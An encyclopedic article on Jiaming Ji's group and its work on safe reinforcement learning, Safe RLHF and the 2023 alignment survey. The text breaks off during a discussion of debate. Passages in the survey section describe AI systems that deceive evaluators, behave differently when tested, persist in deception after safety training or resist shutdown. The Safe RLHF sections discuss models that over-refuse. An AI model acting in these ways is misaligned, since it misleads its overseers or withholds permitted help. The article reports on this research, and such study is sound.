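# Jiaming Ji and the PKU-Alignment group: safe reinforcement learning, the alignment survey and later work

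## Jiaming Ji, his research group and their start in safe reinforcement learning (2022–2023)

Jiaming Ji (吉嘉铭) is a doctoral researcher at Peking University who works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. His adviser is Yaodong Yang, whose group publishes its code as PKU-Alignment. Ji is the first author of a long 2023 survey of the alignment field and a co-author of several methods for making language models less harmful. Before that he worked on simulated robots that had to complete a task without breaking a safety limit, and much of the later work on language models reuses the same mathematics.

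Ji came to Peking University from Zhejiang University, where he worked with Gang Pan on brain-inspired computing and brain-computer interfaces. When Peking University reported on 29 December 2025 that he had been selected as one of its students of the year, it still described him as a doctoral student, from the 2023 intake. Apple lists him among the 2025 recipients of its PhD fellowship in machine learning, under "AI for Ethics and Fairness". Ji writes on his homepage that he is a visiting scholar at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology under Yike Guo, and that he contributed to Baichuan 2, an open language model from the Chinese company Baichuan, and to HKGAI-v1, a model built for Hong Kong. In an older version of the page, he calls himself a core member of the team that fine-tuned Baichuan's models with human feedback.

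The group also has ties to people who work on AI safety policy in China. dblp's *Jiaming Ji* lists Brian Tse as a co-author of the alignment survey. Tse founded Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation concerned with AI safety and governance.

### Learning from human comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. For a language model, the policy is the set of probabilities it gives to possible responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit the reward formula to human judgements, because nobody can write one by hand that rewards good answers to arbitrary questions.

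It starts from a model that has already learned to produce fluent text. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. From many thousands of such choices the developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. They fit the scores so that the gap between two answers predicts how often people prefer one to the other:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

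Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give each answer an even chance, and a 2-point lead for answer A means that people should choose it about 88% of the time.

Developers then train the language model further. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The usual choice has been PPO (proximal policy optimization), which keeps each update small. Developers also subtract a penalty from the score when the model drifts from the original, because the reward model was trained only on answers like the original model's, and its scores for unfamiliar text may be unreliable.

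All of this reduces human opinion to one number. If the people comparing answers care about both usefulness and harm, the score mixes the two in whatever proportion they happened to apply. A developer could keep two scores and add them with a fixed weight, but would have to guess the weight and then find out how much harm it allows. It would be more natural to set a limit on harm and find the weight during training. Robotics researchers had been studying that problem for years as safe reinforcement learning, and *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) described refining language models as an "emerging and crucial" use of it.

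### Rewards with a limit on cost

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the system is in some state *s*, takes an action *a*, collects a reward, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on *s* and *a*. It also pays a cost *c*, for instance for touching an obstacle. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, state the goal for a policy π in the usual way:

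$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^{c}(\pi) \le b, \qquad J^{c}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} c(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

*J* is the expected total reward, *J^c* the expected total cost and *b* the limit. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. A problem with several kinds of cost has a limit for each. The constraint applies to an average, so a policy that does something terrible once in a thousand runs can satisfy it if the costs in the other 999 are low enough.

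The classical way to solve such a problem attaches a price λ, the Lagrange multiplier, to every unit of cost above the limit. The policy maximises *J* − λ(*J^c* − *b*), and after each round the algorithm corrects the price:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J^{c} - b)\big)$$

with η a small step size. Break the limit and safety becomes more expensive to ignore; stay under it and the price falls, down to zero if need be.

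The multiplier λ lags behind the cost. With a limit of 25 and a step size of 0.02, a policy with a cost of 40 raises λ by 0.3. If the policy reacts and the cost drops to 30, λ still rises by another 0.1, because 30 is above the limit. λ therefore peaks at about the time the cost reaches the limit, and the policy keeps becoming more cautious than necessary until λ has come down again. Then the cost rises again. Yang and colleagues stress the related danger that intermediate policies may break the limit, which matters if a real machine has to carry them out during training.

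### Two early methods: CUP and Augmented PPO

Ji's first two methods address this instability differently. Both came largely from Zhejiang University, with Pan as senior author. Long Yang shares first authorship with Ji on the 2022 paper. Yaodong Yang also co-authored that paper, but not the second.

The 2022 method, constrained update projection (CUP), updates the policy in two steps. It first ignores the cost limit and improves the policy for reward, with a penalty for moving far from the old policy. The resulting interim policy may be unsafe, but the algorithm does not use it to choose actions. It then looks for a policy that keeps the estimated cost within the limit and is as close as possible to the interim one, and this becomes the new policy.

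Most of CUP's ingenuity is in how it estimates the cost of a new policy using only data from the old one. It adds together the old policy's measured cost, the change predicted from how costly individual actions turned out to be, and a safety margin. The margin grows with the distance between the two policies, so larger updates face a stricter test. The projection still uses a Lagrange multiplier, but here it weighs cost against closeness to the interim policy. An older method, constrained policy optimization (CPO, 2017), replaces the true problem with a simplified one and has to invert a very large matrix at each step, whereas CUP needs only ordinary gradient steps.

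Yang and colleagues also prove that after each update, the true cost can exceed the limit by at most a certain amount, which shrinks as the updates get smaller. In general, the formula for this amount includes the number of possible states. A robot with continuously varying joint angles and speeds has infinitely many states, so the theorem gives no usable bound for the tasks on which they tested CUP, and the evidence for the method is mostly experimental.

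That case looks strong in the paper's experiments. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with a cost limit of 83, CUP earned an average return of 2,026 at a cost of 80 over ten training runs. The next best return, 1,688, came from FOCOPS, which exceeded the limit with a cost of 102. PPO with a plain Lagrange multiplier had a return of 1,010 and a cost almost exactly at the limit. CUP's average cost was under the limit in all five such tasks, and its return was the highest in four. In the fifth, which used a swimming robot, the methods with higher returns had costs at least twice the limit.

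Augmented PPO keeps the multiplier and tries to stop it swinging. Dai, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty that grows with the square of the deviation from the limit. In the textbook version of this device, the effective price of cost becomes

$$\max\big(0,\ \lambda + \rho\,(J^{c} - b)\big)$$

where ρ sets the strength of the penalty. The extra term responds to the violation as it is now, while λ carries the accumulated record of past violations. In the example above, a fall in cost from 40 to 30 would shrink the extra term by two thirds at once, even as λ crept up. The brake eases before the policy overshoots. Dai and colleagues alternate between updating the policy and updating λ, and report a new state of the art at the time over a broad set of earlier methods, with stable convergence and precise control of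 cost.

### Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe

Outdated software made such methods harder to compare. OpenAI had released a set of test tasks, Safety Gym, in 2019, along with code for four algorithms. By 2023 the code depended on obsolete software, and the link between the tasks and their physics simulator had not been updated since 2021. Ji and his co-authors, by then at Peking University, rebuilt both parts, with Safety-Gymnasium supplying the tasks and OmniSafe the algorithms.

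*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reused OpenAI's three robots and added others, including a racing car and a four-legged "ant". The robots run, circle, push boxes, press buttons or travel to a series of targets. Going too fast, entering hazard zones, knocking over vases or bumping into moving objects counts as a safety violation. Some tasks give the robot only camera images, and in others several learners each control part of one body. The release included its own smaller library, SafePO, with 16 algorithms, which the team ran across 54 environments.

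In the six single-robot speed tasks, adding a Lagrange multiplier to PPO cut the cost by 98% and the reward by 45%. That is a large loss of reward, but part of it was unavoidable because these tasks reward the robot for moving fast and add a cost when it moves too fast. Every constrained algorithm kept its average cost over the six tasks within the cost limit.

Results were much worse on the 20 navigation tasks, where layouts change at random. CUP exceeded the limit in nine of them, by a factor of more than five in two button-pressing tasks. CPO exceeded it in twelve. The plain multiplier, which CUP was meant to improve on, exceeded it in only six, although its costs swung more during training than CPO's did. So the clean record in the 2022 paper does not hold in less predictable environments. Augmented PPO is missing from this table, so its claim to precise cost control was not tested in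 the same way. Other ways of steadying the multiplier did help. Ji and colleagues found that a controller that also reacts to the current violation and its trend was far over the limit for less of its training.

Robots sometimes stayed within the cost limit by doing hardly anything. With the plain multiplier, the car in the button task incurred about half the allowed cost but earned only 1% of the reward that unconstrained PPO did.

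The same paper also compares two implementations of FOCOPS. On that car task, the original implementation earned about half of PPO's reward at six times the cost limit, while SafePO's version earned 4% of PPO's reward at 1.2 times the limit. Since two implementations of one algorithm can differ this much, a method's lead over someone else's in a results table may owe a good deal to the programming.

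*OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) puts 33 algorithms, including CUP, into one framework. They include algorithms that learn from a fixed store of past data and others that plan with a learned model of the world. A layer of interchangeable adapters sits between algorithm and task, so a researcher can switch to a different formulation of the safety problem without rewriting the rest. The team checked its versions of ordinary, unconstrained algorithms against those in two established libraries. The results were mixed in places. Its PPO did far better than both libraries' versions on the ant task, but worse than both on the two-legged "half-cheetah" task.

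According to Ji's homepage, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* accepted the OmniSafe paper in 2024. Ji also calls OmniSafe the most popular framework in its field there. Outside the group, *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) lists SafePO among the public resources for safe reinforcement learning, and *CSPO* (2026), a paper on a newer method, describes CUP's two steps in an appendix. Both papers suggest that the group's work has a place in the specialist literature, but they don't show how many people use its software.

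### From robots to language models

Whether this work is relevant to chatbots depends on where the cost comes from. In one Safety-Gymnasium task, two robot hands throw and catch a ball, and the cost is 1 whenever a certain finger joint bends more than 10 degrees in either direction, and 0 otherwise. The simulator measures the angle exactly, so a report that the algorithm kept to the cost limit is reliable. Experiments like this can show whether an optimiser respects a limit on a measurable quantity, how much reward it loses by doing so, and how badly the multiplier oscillates during training. These are properties of the algorithm, and there is no obvious reason they would disappear when the policy produces text.

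Someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful, whereas a joint angle can be measured directly. A model fitted to such judgements is then used in place of a measured cost. Keeping that model's output below a limit shows only that the *estimated* harm is low, and training will tend to find answers whose harm the model underestimates. Results from Safety-Gymnasium provide no evidence about this problem, because its costs contain no error to exploit. Ji and colleagues are cautious about moving from simulation to complex real-world uses, and they note that their constraints leave out human-centred concerns that arise when people and AI work together.

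The navigation results are probably a better guide for chatbots than the speed results, since what users type varies at least as much as the position of a few obstacles. They also illustrate a failure to expect in chatbots, which is a model that refuses every request. Like the idle car, it would score perfectly if a limit on harm were the only criterion.

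## Safe RLHF: separating helpfulness from harm (2023–2026)

To set a limit on harm, a developer needs harm scores that do not also reflect helpfulness. Ji, Liu and colleagues knew of no dataset that ranked answers separately for harm and helpfulness, so they built one and presented it in *BeaverTails* (2023).

### Two rankings for the same answers

The questions came from an earlier collection of red-team prompts, which people had written to provoke harmful replies. For the first release, the small open chat model Alpaca-7B wrote several answers to each. More than 70 crowdworkers first checked each question and answer together against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violation, financial crime, self-harm and child abuse. They marked the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any category, so a dangerous question with a responsible answer could pass. They then ranked the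 answers to each question once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, so accurate instructions for making methamphetamine would rank high for helpfulness but at the bottom for harmlessness.

The larger release has 333,963 safety labels but only 99,734 distinct pairs, because several people labelled each pair. It also has 361,903 comparisons for helpfulness and the same number for harmlessness. Annotators agreed 81.68% of the time on the safety label, 62.39% on helpfulness and 60.91% on harmlessness. Two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so the rankings are a much noisier signal than the label. The rules also required every safe answer to rank above every unsafe one, so agreement was probably even lower when both answers were safe or both were unsafe.

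The group's follow-up dataset, *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024), grades safety on several levels. It also includes single preferences, where annotators weigh helpfulness and harm in one judgement, so that researchers can compare these with separate rankings for each. In the group's tests on Llama models, separate rankings made the models significantly safer, and training on the new data produced more helpful and less harmful models than training on BeaverTails.

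### From two rankings to one objective

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) used such data to train language models with a Lagrange multiplier, as earlier work had done in robotics. Josef Dai is the first author, and Ji is one of four equal contributors.

They train two models. The reward model *R* learns from the helpfulness ranking alone, with the usual loss for comparisons:

$$L_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

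Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the more helpful answer and *y_l* the less helpful one. The cost model *C* learns from the harmlessness ranking, and there *y_w* stands for the more *harmful* answer. Its loss has an extra part:

$$L_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(C(x,y_w) - C(x,y_l)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(s_w C(x,y_w)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l C(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The sign *s* is +1 for an answer that annotators labelled harmful and −1 for a safe one. Comparisons alone determine only the differences between costs. Adding 100 to every cost would leave the first term unchanged, so a limit on cost would be meaningless. The second term pushes the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Dai and colleagues describe this as comparing each answer with an imaginary borderline one whose cost is exactly zero. On this reading, σ(*C*) is the predicted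 chance that an answer counts as harmful. A cost of 2 corresponds to 88%, and a cost of −1 to 27%.

What they want is the most helpful policy that never gives a harmful answer:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x,y) \le 0 \ \text{ for every prompt } x \text{ and response } y$$

where θ stands for the language model's parameters. Nobody can check every possible response, so Dai and colleagues replace this with a condition on the average:

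$$\max_\theta\ J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \le 0$$

*J_R* is the average reward, and the constant *d* sets how strict the limit is. With *d* = 3, the average cost has to be −3 or lower. The multiplier λ then turns the constrained problem into a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \max_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \big[-J_R(\theta) + \lambda\, J_C(\theta)\big]$$

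Training alternates between updating the language model with PPO and correcting λ in the usual way, here based on a moving average of recent costs. The algorithm updates the logarithm of λ, so the multiplier can become very small but never reaches zero. As in ordinary RLHF, a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point.

Suppose response A has reward 3 and cost 2, while response B has reward 1 and cost −1. If the score is reward minus λ times cost, A gets 3 − 2λ and B gets 1 + λ, so B scores higher once λ exceeds 2/3. If the model mostly writes answers like A, the average cost is above zero, so λ rises past 2/3 and training starts to favour answers like B. A flat refusal with reward −2 and cost −3 would beat B only when λ is above 1.5. Training therefore favours the careful answer, B, if λ settles near 1, but would teach the model to refuse if λ stayed at 5.

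### Three rounds on Alpaca-7B

Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B. In each round they collected answers from the current model, had people annotate them, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the language model. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the model with prompts and added the successful ones to the prompt set. The limit on average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two.

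Human evaluators preferred the final model to Alpaca-7B by 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. The share of answers that crowdworkers flagged as harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Both helpfulness and harmlessness improved greatly, but the starting point was weak and the team used its own test prompts. Some of these came from the same red-team sessions as the training prompts, although the team kept them out of training. All the conversations had a single turn.

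Dai and colleagues also tried subtracting cost from reward with a fixed weight, using seven values from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but were still worse than Safe RLHF in GPT-4's evaluation. In theory, fixing the weight at the value where λ settles gives the same optimum as Safe RLHF. So either the best weight lay between the ones they tried, or adjusting λ during training helps. Testing more closely spaced weights would have helped distinguish these explanations.

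The evidence for separate annotation is more mixed. Agreement between crowdworkers was 69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety, against 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. But in BeaverTails, agreement on separate rankings had been only 61–62%. The answers and the annotators' training may have differed, so this does not refute the benefit, but it suggests that separating the questions does not guarantee clearer judgements. The effect on training was clearer. A model trained on single preferences became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved far less than under Safe RLHF.

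### An average can hide harm

The main objection is that Safe RLHF replaces a limit on the cost of every response with a limit on the average cost. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and a tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1, so the model meets a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is almost certainly harmful. Lowering the limit to −3 would rule out this batch, but not one with nine responses at −5 and one at 15.

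Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this "safety compensation" and show that it happens in practice. They measured an average cost of −12.50 for Safe RLHF's version of Alpaca-7B, yet 9.4% of its answers had a positive cost. Their method, RePO, replaces each cost *C* with max(*C*, 0), so that safe answers no longer offset unsafe ones. In the ten-response example, the average becomes 0.8, all from the unsafe answer. The penalty weight keeps growing, up to a cap, as long as any sampled answer has a positive cost.

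The cost model rated 96.08% of RePO's answers safe, against 90.58% for Safe RLHF. On the newer Llama3.2-3B the gap was wider, at 91.46% against 76.74%. RePO also scored higher on helpfulness on both models. Because Peng and colleagues trained and tested with the same cost model, the GPT-4 ratings are a useful check. On a largely different set of prompts, GPT-4 also ranked RePO higher but gave both methods much lower safety rates on Alpaca, 72% for RePO and 51% for Safe RLHF. RePO looks like the most direct answer to the objection, though it only reduces violations on sampled prompts and cannot rule them out elsewhere.

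A group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst has worked on a different weakness, that a measured average may be wrong. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) train the model against a deliberately pessimistic limit, then use held-out prompts to calculate an upper bound on its average cost. If the bound is above the limit, the algorithm returns no model. In 30 trials with an allowed failure rate of 10%, it never returned an unsafe model. In single runs at five limits, Safe RLHF missed the two strictest and the new method met all five.

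This guarantee still lets safe answers compensate for harmful ones, because it concerns the average. At 90% confidence, the ten responses above would fail the test because they are too few to trust an average of −0.1. With 10,000 responses in the same proportions, the upper bound would drop below zero and the model would pass, despite a thousand harmful responses. Chittepu and colleagues also assume that users will send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, which is a strong assumption when people are trying to break a model.

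The Amherst group's next method, presented in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), compares the whole distribution of costs. It sorts the costs of the new model and a reference model from lowest to highest and compares them rank by rank. A weighting sets how much each part of the range matters, so a developer can concentrate on the worst answers. However, the constraint adds up only the improvements. The tail can therefore get worse without penalty if other parts of the range improve enough, and the formal guarantee applies only if no such worsening remains.

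Five of the seven weightings produced a larger share of safe answers than Safe RLHF's 93%, and two produced a smaller share. The best, at 97%, counted only the answers scored as most harmful, but lost some helpfulness. Weighting all ranks equally gave 92%. On HarmBench, a separate set of adversarial prompts, the variant with exponentially growing weight on the tail won 28% of comparisons with Safe RLHF, lost 20% and tied the rest. Giving more weight to the worst cases seems to help, but the gain over a well-tuned average was modest.

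### Whose judgement the cost model learns

All of these methods take as given the cost model's scores, which predict how a particular group of people would label an answer. Dai and colleagues kept about 70 of about 200 candidate annotators, after a test that required 90% agreement with the research team's answers. The team then sampled every batch and accepted it only if agreement was at least 90%. These checks make the labels more consistent and keep them close to the team's guidelines. The fall to 2.45% is therefore a fall in harm as those guidelines define it. One of the 14 harm categories is "Controversial Topics, Politics", which annotators in another country, or with another brief, might not treat as harm.

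The size of a cost also doesn't directly measure severity. The safe/unsafe term rewards confidence that an answer is harmful, so an obvious insult could get a higher cost than a subtly wrong medical dose. The ranking term pushes costs to reflect severity, but only to the extent that annotators agree on it. An average of these costs has no clear unit, which makes the choice between limits of 0 and −3 hard to interpret.

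In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue that Safe RLHF's cost model is often wrong even about plain cases because it reacts to alarming words. It scored one answer as unsafe for telling a novelist that a character could not realistically pick a lock without a lockpick and should call a locksmith. On XSTest, a benchmark that mixes harmless questions that sound dangerous with harmful ones, the cost model scored 0.07 on Safe RLHF's answers. Human judges scored 0.89, and Pandit and colleagues' own model scored 0.91.

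These figures are bad enough to need explaining. On another set of 1,000 prompts, Pandit and colleagues report that the Safe RLHF cost model passed only 94 of Safe RLHF's own answers. When Peng and colleagues used a published version of the same model, it passed over 90%. The two teams used different prompts and may also have applied the model or its threshold differently. Keyword sensitivity is a plausible fault, but its extent is unclear.

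Pandit and colleagues also offer a structural explanation. A prompt with *k* answers has *k*(*k* − 1)/2 comparisons but only *k* safety labels, so they expect the comparisons to outweigh the labels and push some safe answers above zero. Dai and colleagues' loss does not have this imbalance, because it includes two label terms for every comparison, however many answers there are.

Pandit and colleagues drop comparisons and instead train a classifier on 2,500 answers labelled safe or unsafe. Dai and colleagues had found that using a classifier's output as the cost improved harmlessness much less than their combined model did. The two results conflict, and differences in data could explain either. Pandit and colleagues also replace the moving multiplier with a fixed penalty that applies only when the average cost is over the limit. Human evaluators gave their system a win rate of 59% against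 Safe RLHF for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness, with ties counted as half. The constraint still concerns an average, despite the word "certifiable". The proof also requires a penalty large enough for the chosen error, but the team picked a moderate value by trial for the experiments.

### Cheaper ways to use the same labels

Safe RLHF requires a lot of memory because reinforcement learning keeps several large models loaded at once. SafeDPO, which Geon-Hyeong Kim and colleagues introduced in 2025, avoids reinforcement learning by building on direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. According to *BSO* (2026), a paper on a competing method, SafeDPO's main step is to swap the two answers when the preferred one is unsafe and the other is safe, so that the model is trained to prefer the safe answer. An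 extra margin strengthens that preference for such pairs. *BSO* criticises the margin as a heuristic that does not follow from the objective.

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) have the model write several answers, then return the one with the highest reward minus λ times cost. Because raising λ never increases the expected cost in their formulation, they can set it beforehand with a binary search on a small set of prompts. Changing the cost limit requires repeating the search but not retraining the model. The guarantee covers only the expected cost, so the compensation problem remains.

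They compared this approach with SafeDPO and Safe RLHF on Llama-3.2-3B. According to the Peking group's published reward and cost models, it was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, according to both those models and GPT-4o-mini's ratings. So by 2026, the methods that needed less compute had come close to Safe RLHF but had not replaced it.

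Chittepu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o-mini's ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the dedicated reward and cost models. Both of a GPT judge's ratings may partly measure general quality, which would make the judge less useful as an independent check on harm. The dedicated models separate helpfulness from harm, but every comparison that uses them reflects the annotators' standards and the cost model's mistakes.

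### Video and images

The group extended the same separation to video with *SafeSora* (2024), a dataset for text-to-video generation. It contains 14,711 prompts, about 45% of them from real internet users, along with 57,333 prompt-video pairs and 51,691 sets of human preferences. As in BeaverTails, annotators judge the output together with the request. They assess whether the video follows the instructions and whether it is safe in that context. The team used the data to train a moderation model and models that predict preferences. They also tested two simple ways to improve the output: training a model to rewrite prompts and fine-tuning the video generator.

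*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the use of separate reward and cost models to systems that answer questions about images. The team compared it with several earlier methods, including two versions of MM-RLHF, one trained for helpfulness and the other for safety. The safety version improved on some measures and got worse on others. Across the benchmarks, Safe RLHF-V balanced helpfulness and safety best and clearly outperformed ordinary RLHF.

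## The 2023 survey: a map of the alignment field

In October 2023 a larger team that included Ji posted "AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey", which tried to describe the whole field that methods like Safe RLHF belong to. Ji, Tianyi Qiu, Boyuan Chen and Borong Zhang were equal first contributors, and their co-authors worked in China, Britain and the United States. Alignment researchers from outside the team, including David Krueger, Anca Dragan and Stephen Casper, commented on the manuscript.

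Later versions of the survey cover experiments from December 2023 in which a weak model supervises a stronger one, and a 2024 finding that standard safety training can fail to remove deceptive behaviour. They also discuss AI as part of society, drawing on questions from a Singapore conference held after the first version came out. *ACM Computing Surveys* published a shorter version, "AI Alignment: A Contemporary Survey", online in November 2025 and in its April 2026 issue.

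*Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) condensed the survey into 21 pages of Chinese for a computational linguistics conference in Taiyuan. Its abstract quotes the 2023 statement in which AI experts and public figures ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The survey's current English abstract says only this about risk: the dangers of misalignment grow as systems become more capable.

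### Four objectives

Ji and co-authors acknowledge that alignment has no universally accepted definition. "Human intentions" could be those of one user or of humanity, and following an instruction doesn't always serve the wish behind it. They therefore describe an aligned system by four properties, abbreviated as RICE.

Robustness means that a system behaves as intended in unfamiliar situations and under attack. A chatbot is not robust if it refuses a dangerous request but complies when the user puts the same request in a jailbreak prompt. Interpretability means that people can understand how a system reaches its decisions, and that the reasoning it presents is truthful. A model falls short of this if it gives a respectable reason for an answer it reached in some other way. Controllability means that people can direct, correct and stop a system, so a system that resists being shut down is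 not controllable. Ethicality means that a system respects moral standards and social norms, which a hiring tool biased against an ethnic group would violate.

The team calls these intermediate objectives. People want them because they help a system act on human intentions and values, but a system can have one of them without being aligned. A model that obeys every order is easy to control, but a criminal could order it to help design a pathogen. Ji and co-authors treat such misuse as a borderline alignment problem, since the system is aligned with its user but not with society.

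Researchers at Anthropic had proposed a simpler standard in 2021, that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Ji and co-authors consider this too narrow, and add controllability and robustness. Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness mostly describe good answers. It is hard to tell from a sample of ordinary answers whether people can still switch the system off, or whether its good behaviour will survive an attack. RICE does not list helpfulness, which was one of Safe RLHF's two goals, as a separate principle. The general definition of alignment covers it only as part of serving people's intentions.

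RICE works less well as a way of sorting research. A table in the survey matches each research direction to its primary and secondary objectives, and every governance practice in it has all four as primary objectives. This is defensible, because a law or an audit can require any property, but it doesn't help distinguish one governance practice from another. Among technical methods, the objectives often repeat the chapter headings. The three algorithmic approaches to unfamiliar data have robustness as their only objective, and the four classic proposals for supervising very capable systems all have controllability as their primary objective. RICE is probably more useful as a checklist for a single system.

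### The alignment cycle

The survey's other framework is a cycle that starts from alignment requirements. These specify which forms of robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality developers want, in which settings, and how to measure them. Forward alignment trains a system to meet the requirements. Backward alignment checks how well the system meets them in practice, governs its use, and revises the requirements for the next round of training.

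Safe RLHF did this on a small scale by training Alpaca-7B in three rounds, with new attacks and a stricter cost limit after the first round. Ji and co-authors want systems checked before, during and after training, and while people are using them.

Forward alignment has two parts. The first, learning from feedback, concerns how people tell a system whether its behaviour was good. They can label examples with the right answer, score an output, demonstrate the task or compare outputs. Comparisons are the easiest to give, but they don't show how much better one output is than another. In an example the survey takes from Casper and colleagues, action A always has a value of 1, while action B has a value of 10 in 40% of cases and 0 otherwise. A wins 60% of comparisons, so a reward model fitted with the logistic formula would score A about 0.4 points higher than B, even though B is worth 4 on average.

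The second part, learning under distribution shift, deals with systems that behave well in training and badly elsewhere. The main worry is goal misgeneralisation, where a system remains competent but pursues the wrong goal. If the training data fits both "do what people want" and "get people's approval", the system may learn either. A system can also cause the shift itself, as when a recommendation algorithm makes its users' tastes easier to satisfy.

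Some remedies change the training procedure, for instance by looking for relationships that hold across several datasets. An image classifier should then learn to recognise a cow by its shape, not by the grass it usually stands on. Other remedies broaden the training data. Adversarial training adds inputs designed to make the system fail, and cooperative training exposes it to other agents.

Backward alignment begins with assurance, which means gathering evidence that a trained system is aligned. Developers run safety evaluations, have red teams provoke failures, inspect the network's internal workings and test its moral judgements. Behavioural tests are weakest against a system that acts differently when tested. Ji and co-authors cite simulated organisms that evolved to tell the test environment from the normal one and reproduced more slowly in tests. They regard interpretability tools as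 a possible answer, but note that these tools are hard to scale and that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts. The other half of backward alignment is governance, which is needed because no set of tests can reproduce everything that happens in use.

### Why not inner and outer alignment?

Many alignment researchers instead divide the problem into outer alignment, which is whether the objective given to the system matches what its designers want, and inner alignment, which is whether the system's behaviour reflects that objective. Ji and co-authors repeat the criticisms that people use these terms to mean different things and that the division can create problems nobody needs to solve to build a safe system. Their own categories follow the stages of development and point to existing lines of research.

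Ji and colleagues concede that learning from feedback roughly corresponds to outer alignment and learning under distribution shift to inner alignment. The forward half of their framework is therefore closer to a relabelling than to a new theory, and it keeps some of the ambiguity of the older distinction. The survey illustrates goal misgeneralisation with a robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but instead moved between the ball and the camera, so that human evaluators thought it had succeeded. However, the hand did this during training, and people rewarded it. That looks like a fault in the feedback, which would explain the behaviour without any change of environment.

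The backward half is a better argument for the cycle, because the inner/outer split alone has no obvious place for an outside audit or the decision to change a requirement after release.

### What human feedback leaves out

Ji and co-authors accept that RLHF works well enough to have become the standard method for language models, but they see two basic limits. The first is that a person's choice between two answers gives little information about why they made it. In their example, a system must prove or refute a mathematical hypothesis, and a sophisticated false proof can fool the evaluator. The evaluator's choices then fit the goal of writing convincing proofs as well as they fit the goal of writing sound ones. More comparisons of the same kind will not distinguish the two goals if the evaluator keeps making the same mistake.

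In mathematics, software can now check whether a formal proof is valid, but no such checker exists for legal advice or a city's transport plan. The team suggests richer feedback, such as written comments and real-time interaction, and Ji's group later tested this idea with feedback in ordinary language.

A reward model starts from a model trained on a vast amount of human writing, from which it could learn that people dislike being tricked. Ji and co-authors argue that this does not make it interpret later feedback in that light, and that training can even redirect what it has learned about human intentions toward manipulation. They attribute part of the problem to language models' limited ability at the time to apply facts from training in a new context, so this part of the argument may weaken as models improve.

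The second limit is that RLHF usually treats feedback as if it came from one person. A single reward score hides people's disagreements about contentious questions. The same criticism applies to Safe RLHF, because its separate scores for helpfulness and harm each merge the views of many annotators.

The team mainly suggests democratic input, which means asking a representative sample of people and combining their views using methods from social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision. Such a sample is hard to get because, by the figure they cite, 33% of the world's people have no internet access. They also discuss building in general principles, such as treating similar cases alike and allowing for moral progress. Moral progress became the subject of the group's ProgressGym benchmark.

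### Supervising systems that people cannot judge

RLHF also depends on people being able to recognise a good answer. Scalable oversight is the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge reliably unaided. The simplest approach is to give evaluators AI help or replace some of their judgements with a model's. In one experiment the survey cites, model-written critiques helped people find flaws they had missed. Ji and co-authors then describe four more ambitious proposals, each relying on an assumption that could fail.

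In debate, two AI systems give competing answers and attack each other's arguments, and a human judge picks the winner. The judge only has to follow the dispute, not solve the problem. This works if it is generally easier to argue for the truth than for a falsehood, but a dishonest debater might make an argument so tangled that nobody can find the error. Letting debaters cross-examine each other about earlier claims doesn't solve that problem, but it does discourage them from changing their story, because an opponent can show the judge any contradiction.

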